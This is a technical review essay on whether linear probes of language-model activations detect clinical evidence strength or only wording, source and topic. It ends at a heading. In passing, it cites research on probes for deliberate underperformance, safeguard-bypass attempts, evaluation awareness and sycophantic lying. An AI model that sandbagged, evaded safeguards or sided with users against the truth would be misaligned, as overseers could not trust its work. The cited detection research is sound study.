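Those 1,501 claims are 48.5% of the test set, so always answering "low" is more accurate than the median probe. Only three of the 22 probes clearly beat that rule, those on the two smallest Qwen3 models and on Llama-3.3-70B. The rule's accuracy is also 26.3 points above the median for stated grades, about the same margin as the probes have. The accuracy gap between probes and stated grades is therefore not evidence that the activations contain anything the answers lack.

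A trained classifier should do at least as well as this rule, because it can learn from the training data that "low" is the most common grade. The probes did worse, probably because they overfit. They had thousands of weights and a fairly light penalty, the combination that led one of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes to memorise its training set. Better regularisation would probably have improved the results somewhat, so they may understate what a linear probe can recover.

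The accuracy of the stated grades is just as hard to interpret. Picking one of the four grades at random would give 25% accuracy on average, but a model whose answers don't depend on the claim can score much higher or lower, depending on which grades it gives most often. A model that answers "high" 80% of the time and "very low" otherwise would be right about 7% of the time, while one that answers "low" 80% of the time and "moderate" otherwise would be right about 44% of the time. All the accuracies in the study lie between these two values.

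The results for each grade suggest that the models favored certain grades in their answers. Without examples, the stated grades scored 14.0 points higher than the probe on claims whose actual grade was moderate and 50.6 points lower on those whose actual grade was high. With eight examples, they scored 25.0 points lower than the probe on moderate claims and 19.7 points higher on high ones. Presumably the models overused "moderate" without examples and wrote "high" much more often after seeing them. The examples may have encouraged this, because a quarter of them were graded high, compared with 2.5% of the test claims.

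### Evidence from AUROC and rank order

The rule that always answers "low" has an AUROC of 50 and cannot rank the claims, so the case for a signal in the activations depends on those two measures.

The AUROC somewhat overstates probe performance because it weights the four grades equally, so the 77 high-grade test claims count as much as the 1,501 low-grade ones. More than three-quarters of the high-grade claims in the collection are medical reversals, which are several times longer than the other claims and easy to recognise. If a probe separated the high grade perfectly, an overall AUROC of 71.8 would imply an average of only 62.4 for the other three grades.

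The rank correlation is more robust. A probe that ranked all 77 high-grade claims first and ordered the rest at random would score only about 0.08, so most of the 0.372 must come from ordering the moderate, low and very low claims, nearly all of which describe single trials.

Rank correlation is also the fairer measure of the stated grades, because it doesn't penalise a model for grading consistently too high or too low. If a model distinguished the three Trialstreamer bands perfectly but called them high, moderate and low instead of moderate, low and very low, it would get every one of those claims wrong, yet its rank correlation on them would be 1. Grading consistently too high or too low therefore can't explain the actual correlations of −0.034 and 0.075.

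For this comparison, Tayebi Arasteh used only the grade that the model wrote, which could still underestimate the information available at the output. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, a small model answered YES to everything, although the gap between its logits for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions well. A model that nearly always writes "moderate" might likewise give "low" a higher probability for weaker claims. An expected rank computed from its probabilities for the four grades would show this and be more comparable to the probe's score.

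The probe learned the grading convention from 14,425 labelled claims, while the prompted model was given at most eight. A fairer comparison would fit the probe on the same eight claims, or train the model on thousands of grades before asking it for one. The best rank correlation for any model's stated grades rose from 0.094 without examples to 0.177 with eight, which suggests that at least some models can learn a little of the convention from examples.

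Tayebi Arasteh concedes that better prompts or light training might narrow the gap, and calls the gap an upper bound rather than proof that models cannot express the grade. "Upper bound" describes the gap better than "conservative" does.

### Grades that the claim does not settle

A model could only guess how most of the labels were assigned, because the instruction was to give the strength of the evidence, but those labels were based on how an automated tool ranked a single trial's risk of bias against thousands of others. A GRADE rating covers all the evidence on an outcome, and risk of bias is only one of five reasons for lowering it.

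Reviewers who apply GRADE use information that a one-sentence claim rarely contains. In *Infection prevention and control measures for Ebola and Marburg disease*, one reviewer graded each outcome and another checked the grade. To judge imprecision, they looked for at least 400 events, or at least 800 participants for continuous outcomes. The sentence about polished surfaces gives neither number. It does suggest a trial, and GRADE starts randomised trials at high, but no Trialstreamer claim in this dataset can have that grade. The study had no human raters grade the same sentences, so it is unclear how well even an expert could have done.

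Risk of bias is hard to judge, even for people who assess whole trials. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the study's version gives partial credit for near misses. The median kappa between a panel of raters and another set of human ratings was 0.28. ChatGPT-o3 agreed slightly better with the panel (0.33) and worse with the other human ratings (0.14). Because people agree so poorly on risk of bias, an automated score for it is an unreliable standard for calling a stated grade wrong.

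*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that language models matched the overall risk-of-bias judgement in Cochrane systematic reviews in 57.5% of cases when the question was the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and in 70% when it was the effect of actually following the treatment. So models that assess a trial with a standard checklist recover much of what human reviewers conclude, though agreement depends on the question.

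The smaller sources also have problems. The USPSTF claims name a service without asserting anything about it, as in "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy", so a model has to infer whether the grade concerns benefit, harm or the accuracy of the test. Another entry, on statins to prevent cardiovascular disease in adults aged 40 to 75 with risk factors, is labeled low because it comes from a C recommendation, but a C requires at least moderate certainty. The answer "moderate" would therefore be scored as wrong, although it is defensible under the USPSTF's definition.

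The same judgement can also get two different labels. A claim is graded very low when the USPSTF finds the evidence insufficient, but low when the Community Preventive Services Task Force does.

Tayebi Arasteh describes reversals as statements of the belief that a trial later overturned, but the example printed in full also reports the trial. Researchers gave lockable pesticide boxes to 27,091 households in rural Sri Lanka and compared them with 26,291 households without boxes. The boxes did not clearly reduce self-poisoning (293 against 318 cases per 100,000 people), and the text ends by calling the practice a reversal. The example is labeled "high" for evidence strength and "false" for truth, but the text as written is true and has a very large trial behind it. A model that answered "high" would match the label, but probably because it graded the new trial and not the overturned belief.

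These problems affect the probe too, but training lets it adapt to them. It can learn that long passages about reversals are labelled high without estimating evidence strength at all. The prompted model gets no such training, so its near-zero rank correlation shows only that the prompts failed to make it reproduce these labels, not that it is unable to say how strong evidence is.

### GRADE ratings when the evidence is available

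A better way to test stated grades would be to give a model the studies from a published review, ask it for a GRADE rating and compare its answer with the review's exact rating. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use parts of this design.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews? (2025)* gave 24 models the studies behind Cochrane reviews and asked them for the direction of a treatment's effect. It used the certainty of the evidence only to break down the results.

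*Toward automating GRADE classification (2025)* compares a tool's exact ratings with those of human raters, but the tool is built on a fixed algorithm. The two agreed 63.2% of the time on 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. By the formula for kappa, they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance.

The tool was more accurate on the separate steps than on the final rating. Its accuracy was 0.97 for the number of participants, 0.73 for risk of bias, 0.90 for differences between study results and 0.98 for the quality of the review's methods. Their product is 0.62, close to the overall agreement, as we would expect if the errors were independent and a single error usually changed the final grade. The tool was least accurate on risk of bias, the only one of these steps that contributes to the Trialstreamer labels.

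Developers of working systems have so far kept people involved. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system for drafting clinical guidelines, two AI agents rate certainty in parallel from tables of pooled results. If they disagree, the rating goes to human experts, but the experts will not see cases where both agents make the same error. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the official tool that the GRADE Working Group is developing. The tool applies explicit decision rules under human oversight, and the group plans to add generative AI features.

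*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) is the closest test of prompted models. Four open-weight models answered 65 clinical questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Each model searched two medical databases and read abstracts before giving an answer that included a GRADE rating. Another language model marked the answers against criteria that Gumus had drafted from the reviews and that physicians had not yet checked.

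When the agents could search freely, they stated a certainty within one level of the review's in 96% to 98% of attempts. An agent that always answered "moderate" would do so on 55 of the 65 questions, or 85%. The agents also found the review in 83% to 87% of attempts and could then repeat its rating. The result shows that models can report a grade they have read, which is a different skill from working one out.

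Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the reviews hidden and the search limited to material published before each review's search date, so the agents had to form a judgement from earlier evidence. Of 160 attempts, 43 ended without an answer, mostly because the agents kept searching until they ran out of messages. An AI assistant sorted a sample of transcripts by their main fault. Of 17 failed answers, ten stated a certainty below the review's and two claimed too much.

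Those ten ratings may have been reasonable given what the agents had found. In each case, the assistant also noted that the agent had faithfully reported the evidence available to it. Similarly, one agent in the open search relied on a 2020 Cochrane review and reported low certainty, while the current review finds no difference, with high certainty. An agent can give a wrong grade because its search was poor, even if it correctly judged the studies it found.

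The agents sometimes named an acceptable grade but used wording that did not match it. Cochrane reviewers use a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. In the open search, the agents' wording did not match the certainty in 19% to 33% of attempts, and 92% of those answers also named an acceptable grade. Mismatches were most common for low-certainty evidence, at 48% of attempts. Even after reading the review, the agents described the effect too strongly in 114 of 639 answers (18%).

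Across both kinds of search, 202 answers used wording too strong for the certainty of the evidence. Of these, 92 stated without hedging that a treatment made little or no difference, and Gumus leaves it to the physicians to decide whether that deserves a penalty. The other 110 stated some other effect without the hedge that the evidence called for.

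## Whether the grade signal is more than the wording of a claim

A probe can rank clinical claims by grade without detecting anything about the evidence if something else about the claims varies with the grade. In the collection that Tayebi Arasteh used, a claim's vocabulary, source, topic and truth all vary with its grade.

### Vocabulary

The text-only baseline in the clinical study uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns a text into numbers without a language model. In its simplest form, each word in a claim gets the weight

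(occurrences in the claim) × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of claims in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 claims contain "significantly", each occurrence counts for ln 2.5, or 0.92. If only 50 contain "sham", each occurrence counts for ln 200, or 5.3. Logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points to each grade. Tayebi Arasteh's version also counts short runs of words and letters, so it can use set phrases, but it can't work out what a sentence means.

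This classifier reached an AUROC of 78.9, above even the best probe's 75.7.

Tayebi Arasteh then added the classifier's score to the activations and fitted a combined probe. In every model it did worse than word counts alone, by 2.0 to 7.4 points. A well-fitted classifier can ignore useless inputs, so this loss mostly reflects how the combination was built and doesn't show that the activations add nothing. The combined probe had thousands of weights, so it could overfit. It also received the word-based prediction as a single expected rank, which discards some of the information in the four grade probabilities. A fairer test would combine the four probabilities from each method in a small classifier fitted on separate claims. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a text-only model for unsupported content, the average did better than either one alone.

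A partial correlation avoids some of these problems. It measures how far two quantities still agree after a third has been accounted for. If h is the probe's score, g the grade and t the score from word counts, it is

(r_hg − r_ht r_gt) / √((1 − r_ht²)(1 − r_gt²)),

where r_hg is the correlation between h and g, and so on. With ranks in place of raw values, the median for the clinical claims was 0.114, down from 0.372 before the adjustment. Tayebi Arasteh reports that the remainder was significant in none of the 22 models. That is hard to reconcile with a test set of 3,093 claims, where chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.018. A value of 0.114 is more than six times as large.

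The remainder is therefore probably real, but it could still come from wording. Suppose some property of the wording correlates at 0.5 with the grade, 0.8 with the word-count score and 0.7 with the probe's score, and nothing else connects the three. The probe then detects only wording, yet its partial correlation with the grade, controlling for the word-count score, is 0.17 because that score captures only part of the property.

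Tayebi Arasteh also sampled up to 20,000 pairs of test claims with different grades, measured how similar the wording was in each pair, and checked whether each method scored the higher-graded claim higher. The probes did worse than word counts by 8.4 points on the least similar third of the pairs, 8.9 on the middle third and 8.4 on the most similar third.

The strictest version of the test could not be run because the collection contains almost no near-identical claims with different grades. It would have used only pairs whose word weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Word counts can hardly separate such claims, so any success by the probe would suggest that it detects more than vocabulary. Even the most similar third of the pairs may not have been very similar, since two claims drawn at random usually concern different treatments.

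The probes detect more than a few obvious features of style. They scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used only a claim's length, its share of hedging words and how common its words are. The probes' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.379 with the grade after adjustment for those three features.

### Labels made from word counts

The success of word counts is less surprising given that nearly all the labels are bands of Trialstreamer's automated risk-of-bias score. In *Trialstreamer*, Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020) describe the score as a logistic regression on counts of single words, word pairs and word triples in a trial report's title and abstract. They trained it on 51,429 abstracts for which Cochrane reviewers had already judged the risk of bias.

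So the comparison favored word counts from the start, because the grades themselves came from a classifier that uses word counts. The word-count classifier that predicts these grades is given only the sentence or two that report the main findings, but those words come from the abstract and probably contribute directly to the score. They also help predict what else the abstract contains. A claim that mentions a placebo, for example, probably comes from an abstract that mentions blinding.

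The score is also only a rough guide to a trial's quality. Marshall and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.80 against the reviewers' judgements on 5,715 abstracts kept out of training. When they used the score to pick out trials at low risk of bias, it found 46% of them, and only 44% of the trials it picked were actually at low risk. They intended it for sorting search results, where rough guidance is useful. If it were used as a label for a probe, a model that tracked trial quality more accurately than the score would be marked wrong wherever the two disagreed.

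The wording result is therefore strong evidence about this dataset but weaker evidence about language models. Wording is enough to predict these grades without using activations. Whether the models also represent evidence strength remains unclear, because hardly any of the labels measure it independently of wording.

### Source and topic

Only 741 graded claims come from sources other than Trialstreamer, and each source has its own style, so a probe can do well on the high grade just by detecting the long passages about reversals.

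Within a single source, where this shortcut is unavailable, the median AUROC was 59.9. Trialstreamer contains no high-grade claims. If a probe recognised the high grade perfectly and reached 59.9 on each of the other three grades, its average would be 69.9, close to the median probe's 71.8 on the full collection. Much of the gap between 59.9 and 71.8 may therefore come from recognising where a claim was published.

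Tayebi Arasteh also trained probes on two of the three grading frameworks (Trialstreamer's bands, the USPSTF's letters and the Community Preventive Services Task Force's findings) and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 52.0, slightly below the 53.1 for shuffled labels. A grade probe is therefore unlikely to work on claims from a new source.

It is harder to say what this failure implies about the models, because a model that distinguishes strong from weak evidence well could easily fail this test. The frameworks grade different things, and a band for one trial's risk of bias need not match the strength of a recommendation based on many studies. Some of the training sets are also very limited. When the Community Preventive Services Task Force is held out, the other two frameworks contain only 12 high-grade claims between them.

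An attempt to remove the source from the activations also failed. Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier to identify the source, deleted the eight directions the classifier relied on most, and repeated the transfer test, but the results were not stable.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a purer form of the problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets, one for deduction, one for generalising from observations and one for finding the best explanation. One probe identified the type of reasoning and another identified the dataset, both with 100% accuracy, but these are the same task because each type came from one dataset. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, or chance, after they used regression to remove the effects of the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the activations.

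Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely due to format, but their method guaranteed the fall to chance. Removing the dataset by regression amounts to subtracting each dataset's average activation, which leaves the three groups with the same average. If the model did represent deduction, that information would disappear too. The experiment shows that no later correction can separate the type of reasoning from the dataset in these data.

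Topic is a milder confounder. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on some clinical topics and tested them on others, the median AUROC fell to 58.0, ranging from 42.6 to 72.4 across models. Results for individual topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100.0 for cardiovascular disease. A perfect score is suspicious for a property this hard to predict, and Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high scores to topics whose claims match a single source and pattern of grades.

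Some fields have weaker evidence than others, so a link between topic and grade isn't always an artefact. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* that less than a quarter of the evidence in Cochrane reviews of dentistry had a grade of high or moderate. A probe that gives every dental claim a low grade would often be right, but it wouldn't help a dentist who wants to know which of two treatments has better support.

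### Truth

In the full collection, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2, but the source of the claims may explain much of that. Only 642 graded claims have a definite truth label, and 395 of the 416 false ones are reversals, so a direction that separates reversals from other claims will appear to predict truth.

To separate grade from truth, Tayebi Arasteh built a grid with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. Only two grades had enough claims to stay in the grid, a low grade with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims and a high grade with 117 of each. On this grid, the AUROC for truth fell to 50.4. This drop seemed to be the best evidence that the models represent grade and truth separately.

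Probes for the grade itself also reached an AUROC of 99.9 on the same grid, compared with about 72 on the full collection. The sources explain the difference.

| Grade in the grid | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Low | at least 1,993 of 2,000 from Evidence Inference | all 2,000 from Evidence Inference |
| High | 105 from the Community Preventive Services Task Force, 12 from the USPSTF | at least 116 of 117 from the medical reversals |

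Evidence Inference has no grades, so Tayebi Arasteh assigned "low" to every claim in it that reports a significant difference, reasoning that a single trial is weak evidence. These claims follow one template, as in "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo". The high-grade claims are short statements about services and programmes or long passages about reversals. A probe can separate the two grades just by detecting the Evidence Inference template, so the "grade" direction on this grid probably tracks which source a claim came from.

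A source direction should predict truth at chance here, because the false claims from Evidence Inference are true claims with the effect reversed ("increases" becomes "decreases") and the source unchanged. These claims also largely determine the AUROC. In 89% of the grid's pairs of one true and one false claim, both claims are low grade. Both are high grade in 0.3% of pairs, so separating those perfectly would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the AUROC.

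There was also little truth signal within the low grade. Probes trained to detect truth reached a median AUROC of only 58.5 there, on 34 claims. If half of those claims were true, guessing would give AUROCs centered on 50 with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A direction fitted to something other than truth was therefore unlikely to do better than the truth probes.

Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that truth and source coincide within the high grade, and bases the argument on the low grade instead. But the comparison between the two grades, which defines the grade direction, has the same fault. The grid shows that a direction that picks out claims from one database doesn't indicate whether vitamin A raises or lowers serum iron. This experiment doesn't test whether evidence strength and truth are separate inside these models, though they may well be.

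### Probes for other properties

Probes in other studies can also get the answer from cues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML study, examined probes for undesirable behaviour such as bias and deliberate underperformance. Removing textual evidence of the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

How much activations add to wording depends on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF alone detects both toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98, because such texts contain distinctive words. For sentiment, a method that uses activations reached 0.97 and TF-IDF 0.83. Sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad", which gives an advantage to a model that processes whole sentences. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found a similar advantage for probes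 that identify steps in a model's written reasoning. The exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step that models introduce with stock phrases.

Simple predictors other than text can also compete with a probe. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems with an AUROC 0.11 above that of TF-IDF, but only 0.033 above that of a score fitted to the entropy of the model's output (95% interval for the difference: −0.074 to 0.141). Adding activations to all the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain just included zero. The clinical study doesn't include a comparison with the model's output probabilities.

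*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests when to expect activations to predict more than the text does. In predicting whether an answer would be correct, activations gained about three points or less over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. They gained 7.4 points over TF-IDF in predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model decides whether to refuse, so its activations must contain that decision, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it. Evidence strength also depends on the world, and a model doesn't obviously need to work it out to produce an ordinary answer.

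### Misleading queries

The clearest result in favour of probes comes from a test designed to make word counts fail. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what a model needs to handle a user's request. They gave each request three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained probes on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

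On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The text-only baselines reached 83.3% to 86.0%, so the wording alone was usually enough to predict the labels.

For the harder test, GPT-5 wrote requests whose wording suggests a wrong label. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the answer requires checking live inventory, but the request already contains it. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the requests without seeing the intended labels and checked them for ambiguity, and 220 passed. The first three columns below cover only the requests designed to mislead on that label.

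| Method | Outside information | Processing | Change in the world | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.0% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| Runs of words and letters | 64.9% | 44.3% | 76.7% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8% | 55.7% | 75.3% | 37.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% | 60.5% |

A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate neural network produces to represent a whole text. The probes on the other three models got all three labels right 58.2% to 62.3% of the time. Their lead over the baselines is too large to be an accident of one model. It also grew when the wording became misleading, whereas we would expect it to shrink if the probes relied on the same words as the baselines.

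The probes still lost about a third of their accuracy. On outside information, the Llama probe's lead over the best baseline is six requests out of 77. It did best on changes in the world. Choo and colleagues define that label by the verbs in the request, so a probe has to identify which verb is a command but needs no knowledge of the world. They also note that language models wrote and screened the requests, and they call the test a targeted stress test.

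A careful reader, or a model that had understood the request, could assign all three labels from the text and general knowledge. The sentence about polished and glazed surfaces doesn't give a careful reader enough information to work out its risk-of-bias band. The misleading-query test shows that probes can detect more than vocabulary when the text determines the label, but the text of most of the clinical claims doesn't determine theirs.

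### A corpus that could settle the question

A better test would start with grades that people assigned under one framework. Šuster and colleagues extracted 13,440 GRADE ratings, all from the same source, a set of 2,252 Cochrane reviews. Each rating covers one outcome of one comparison. All four grades are well represented, with 14% of the ratings high, 32% moderate, 34% low and 20% very low.

The sentences in the reviews would not do as claims, however, because their wording often reveals the grade. *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions* reports on a project to standardise such wording, with "results in" for some findings and "likely results in" for less certain ones. Šuster and colleagues found that text mattered to their own classifier. Without it, the F1 score for detecting indirectness fell from 0.41 to 0.24 and the score for publication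 bias from 0.39 to 0.19. (F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of detections that are correct and R is the share of cases detected.)

Researchers could instead write each claim from a template, using only the population, treatment, comparison and outcome. They could then include versions with and without hedges at every grade, so that hedging would no longer predict the grade. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a similar two-by-two design to test whether models recognise evaluations, and found that its probes mostly followed the prompt's format.

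To control for topic, all claims from one review should go into either the training set or the test set, as Šuster and colleagues arranged, and some medical areas should appear only in the test set. Their classifier kept most of its performance when they trained it without mental health reviews and tested it on those alone (an F1 of 0.43, against 0.49 with mental health in the training data). Comparing outcomes within a review would be stricter still, because the population and treatment stay the same while the grade often changes.

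To control for truth, the researchers could write two versions of each claim at all four grades, one that agrees with the review's result and one that contradicts it. The dataset behind *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* already balances its questions across levels of certainty. At the very low grade, the truth label could only show whether a claim agrees with the current estimate, since nobody knows yet which claims are true.

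This design would test whether a model recalls how strong the evidence for a claim is. Using reviews published after the model's training would prevent it from recalling the rating itself. Testing whether a model can judge evidence it is shown would require further prompts that describe the studies, including the near-duplicates that the clinical collection lacks. Two descriptions might read "The large trial was blinded and the small trial was open" and "The small trial was blinded and the large trial was open". They contain the same words and adjacent word pairs in equal numbers, so a classifier that counts only those must give them the same score. The first describes stronger evidence if the two trials are otherwise alike, but human raters would need to confirm the difference in strength for each pair.

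If a probe ranked such pairs correctly in medical areas absent from its training, and across both hedged and plain wording, it would be detecting more than vocabulary, source or topic. If it also worked equally well on claims that agree with the review and claims that contradict it, it would be unlikely to be detecting whether claims are true. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information could be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

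## How model size and type change what can be decoded

Researchers who probe for truth generally expect larger models to have a cleaner internal structure, and experiments on true and false statements mostly support this. The clinical evidence grades and some other quantities don't follow this pattern.

### Truth in larger models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark compared three versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They plotted the models' activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the smallest model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", so a probe trained on one kind would label the other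 backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes also transferred better between topics in the two larger models, where probes trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

Negation shows a similar trend. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* describes probes trained on affirmative statements about six topics and tested on the negated versions. They beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. This is a weak test, since an AUROC of 0.51 counts as beating chance. Still, failure on every topic is what we would expect if, of the two directions Bürger and colleagues proposed, the one that flips under negation is at least as long as the general truth direction. Llama-3.1-8B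 also did as well as the older and larger Llama-2-13B, so parameter count isn't the only thing that matters.

The most systematic evidence comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They tested 20 base models (models without further training to follow instructions) from five families. Their statements came in pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", which is false. The wrong answer is always true of someone else, so the words alone give little away. They measured the error of a probe as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the curve

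E(N) = 0.15 N^−0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^−0.22, or 0.86. In the other families the factor ranged from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3. Some of these fits prove little (OLMo-3 contributed two sizes, and a line fits any two points), but the error fell with size in all five families. These figures are for a probe that uses every layer and every token. A logistic regression on the last token alone followed the same kind of curve.

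### Evidence grades in larger models

Tayebi Arasteh found the reverse for evidence grades in the Qwen3 family. The vector lengths in the table come from the models' published configurations. The last column shows how much worse a probe did with both the activations and the word-count score than word counts did alone.

| Qwen3 model | Numbers per vector | AUROC of the grade probe | Combined probe minus word counts |
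|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,024 | 75.7 | −2.0 |
| 1.7B | 2,048 | 75.1 | −3.5 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 73.4 | −4.2 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 71.8 | −4.7 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 70.4 | −7.2 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 72.5 | −4.7 |

A line fitted to these six AUROCs falls by 2.7 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Tayebi Arasteh also reports a fall of 1.5 points across all 22 models, but this is due to the Qwen3 models. A line fitted to the published AUROCs of the other 16 rises by about 0.3 points per tenfold increase. Gemma-2 scored 72.3 at 9 billion parameters and 72.4 at 27 billion, while Llama went from 71.3 at 8 billion to 72.7 at 70 billion. The study therefore gives good evidence that grades do not become much easier to decode in larger models, but it supports a decline only within the Qwen3 family.

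### Why the decline might have happened

Tayebi Arasteh suggests that a small model stays close to the surface wording, which a linear probe can read directly, while a larger one turns the wording into more abstract features. This could explain the decline, since the grade signal comes mainly from wording. The clusters around "eighty" in the smallest LLaMA-2 model fit this idea.

The study didn't test this explanation directly, but the last column of the table counts against it. The combined probe receives the word-count score as an extra input, so it doesn't have to recover the wording from the activations. If the problem in larger models were that the wording is hard to read from the activations, this extra input should have narrowed the difference between sizes. But the combined probe's AUROC fell from 76.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 71.7 at 14 billion, almost exactly as much as the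 activation-only probe's.

Overfitting fits the table better. Between the 0.6B and 14B models, the vectors become five times as long, while the number of training claims (14,425) and the penalty setting stay the same, so the risk of overfitting grows. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of logistic regression, gives an idea of how much this could matter. For two equally common classes with normally distributed activations, an unpenalised classifier has an AUROC on new data of about

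Φ(Δ²√(1 − γ) / √(2(Δ² + 4γ))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the distance between the classes in standard deviations, and γ is the vector length divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the best possible probe would reach 0.80 on both models, which corresponds to a Δ of 1.19. After training on 14,425 examples, the AUROC would be 0.77 with 1,024 numbers per vector and only 0.68 with 5,120. That is a larger fall than the real one, as we would expect, since the real probes had a penalty. Overfitting could thus produce the whole decline even if the grade were equally decodable in both models.

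It would also help explain the recovery at 32 billion parameters, where the vectors aren't any longer than at 14 billion. But it can't fully explain the results across families, because the probe did better on Llama-3.3-70B than on Llama-3.1-8B, even though the larger model's vectors have 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the smaller model's.

Longer vectors don't always call for more labels, either. Wu and Wei found that 8,200 labels took the truth probe halfway from chance to its best error in the 0.5-billion model, while 240 were enough in the 72-billion model. They extended their curve to any number of labels, D:

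E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N).

With 14,425 labels, this gives a truth AUROC of about 0.75 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.89 at 14 billion. The difference is likely that the truth signal is strong and grows with model size, which more than makes up for the extra weights, while a weak signal that stays the same does not.

A researcher could easily check this by reducing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions, as Rathmayr and colleagues did in their study of unsupported answers, or by tuning the penalty separately for each model. Tayebi Arasteh reports neither test.

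Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, may also have affected the results. Tayebi Arasteh loaded the six models with at least 27 billion parameters in 4-bit form and the rest in 16-bit form. Quantization can't explain the decline in Qwen3, since the five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all ran in 16-bit form. But it could still have lowered the scores of the largest models and hidden an improvement.

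Quantization changes activations. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier distinguished the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model with almost perfect accuracy. This need not harm a grade probe, because the probe is trained and tested on the same version. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) found that quantized models separate true from false statements internally much as the originals do. The models' answers usually changed little as well, but there were exceptions. On statements joined by "and", one 4-bit method reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 92% to 74%, while with another it was 93%. Neither study tested evidence grades, and the clinical study doesn't compare the same model at two levels of precision.

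### Reasoning, medical and instruction training

The four models trained to write out their reasoning had AUROCs 2.2 points lower on average than the 18 other models. Part of this gap comes from size, since all four have at least 7 billion parameters, and leaving out the smaller general models reduces the gap to about 1.7 points. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B, the R1 distillation of Llama-8B scored 1.5 points lower, but HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, scored 0.2 points higher. With only four models, it is hard to say whether training on reasoning generally lowers the score.

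Medical training had no reliable effect. The six medical models scored 1.2 points below the general ones, a difference that wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points without the general models below 7 billion parameters. Models trained on medical papers have seen far more discussion of trial quality, so this result is a little surprising if the probe detects evidence strength. It is less surprising if the probe mostly detects vocabulary, which any of these models can process.

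Instruction training seems to leave the basic structure of how a model represents truth in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a truth direction found in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B could flip the True/False answers of the instruction-tuned version about as effectively as that version's own direction. But according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the later stages of training move the representation of sycophantic lying, or siding with a user against the truth, further from the representations of other kinds of lying, and probes transfer between them less well than in the base model. A probe for plain factual statements may therefore keep working after instruction training while a more general lie detector does not.

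### What is left after output confidence

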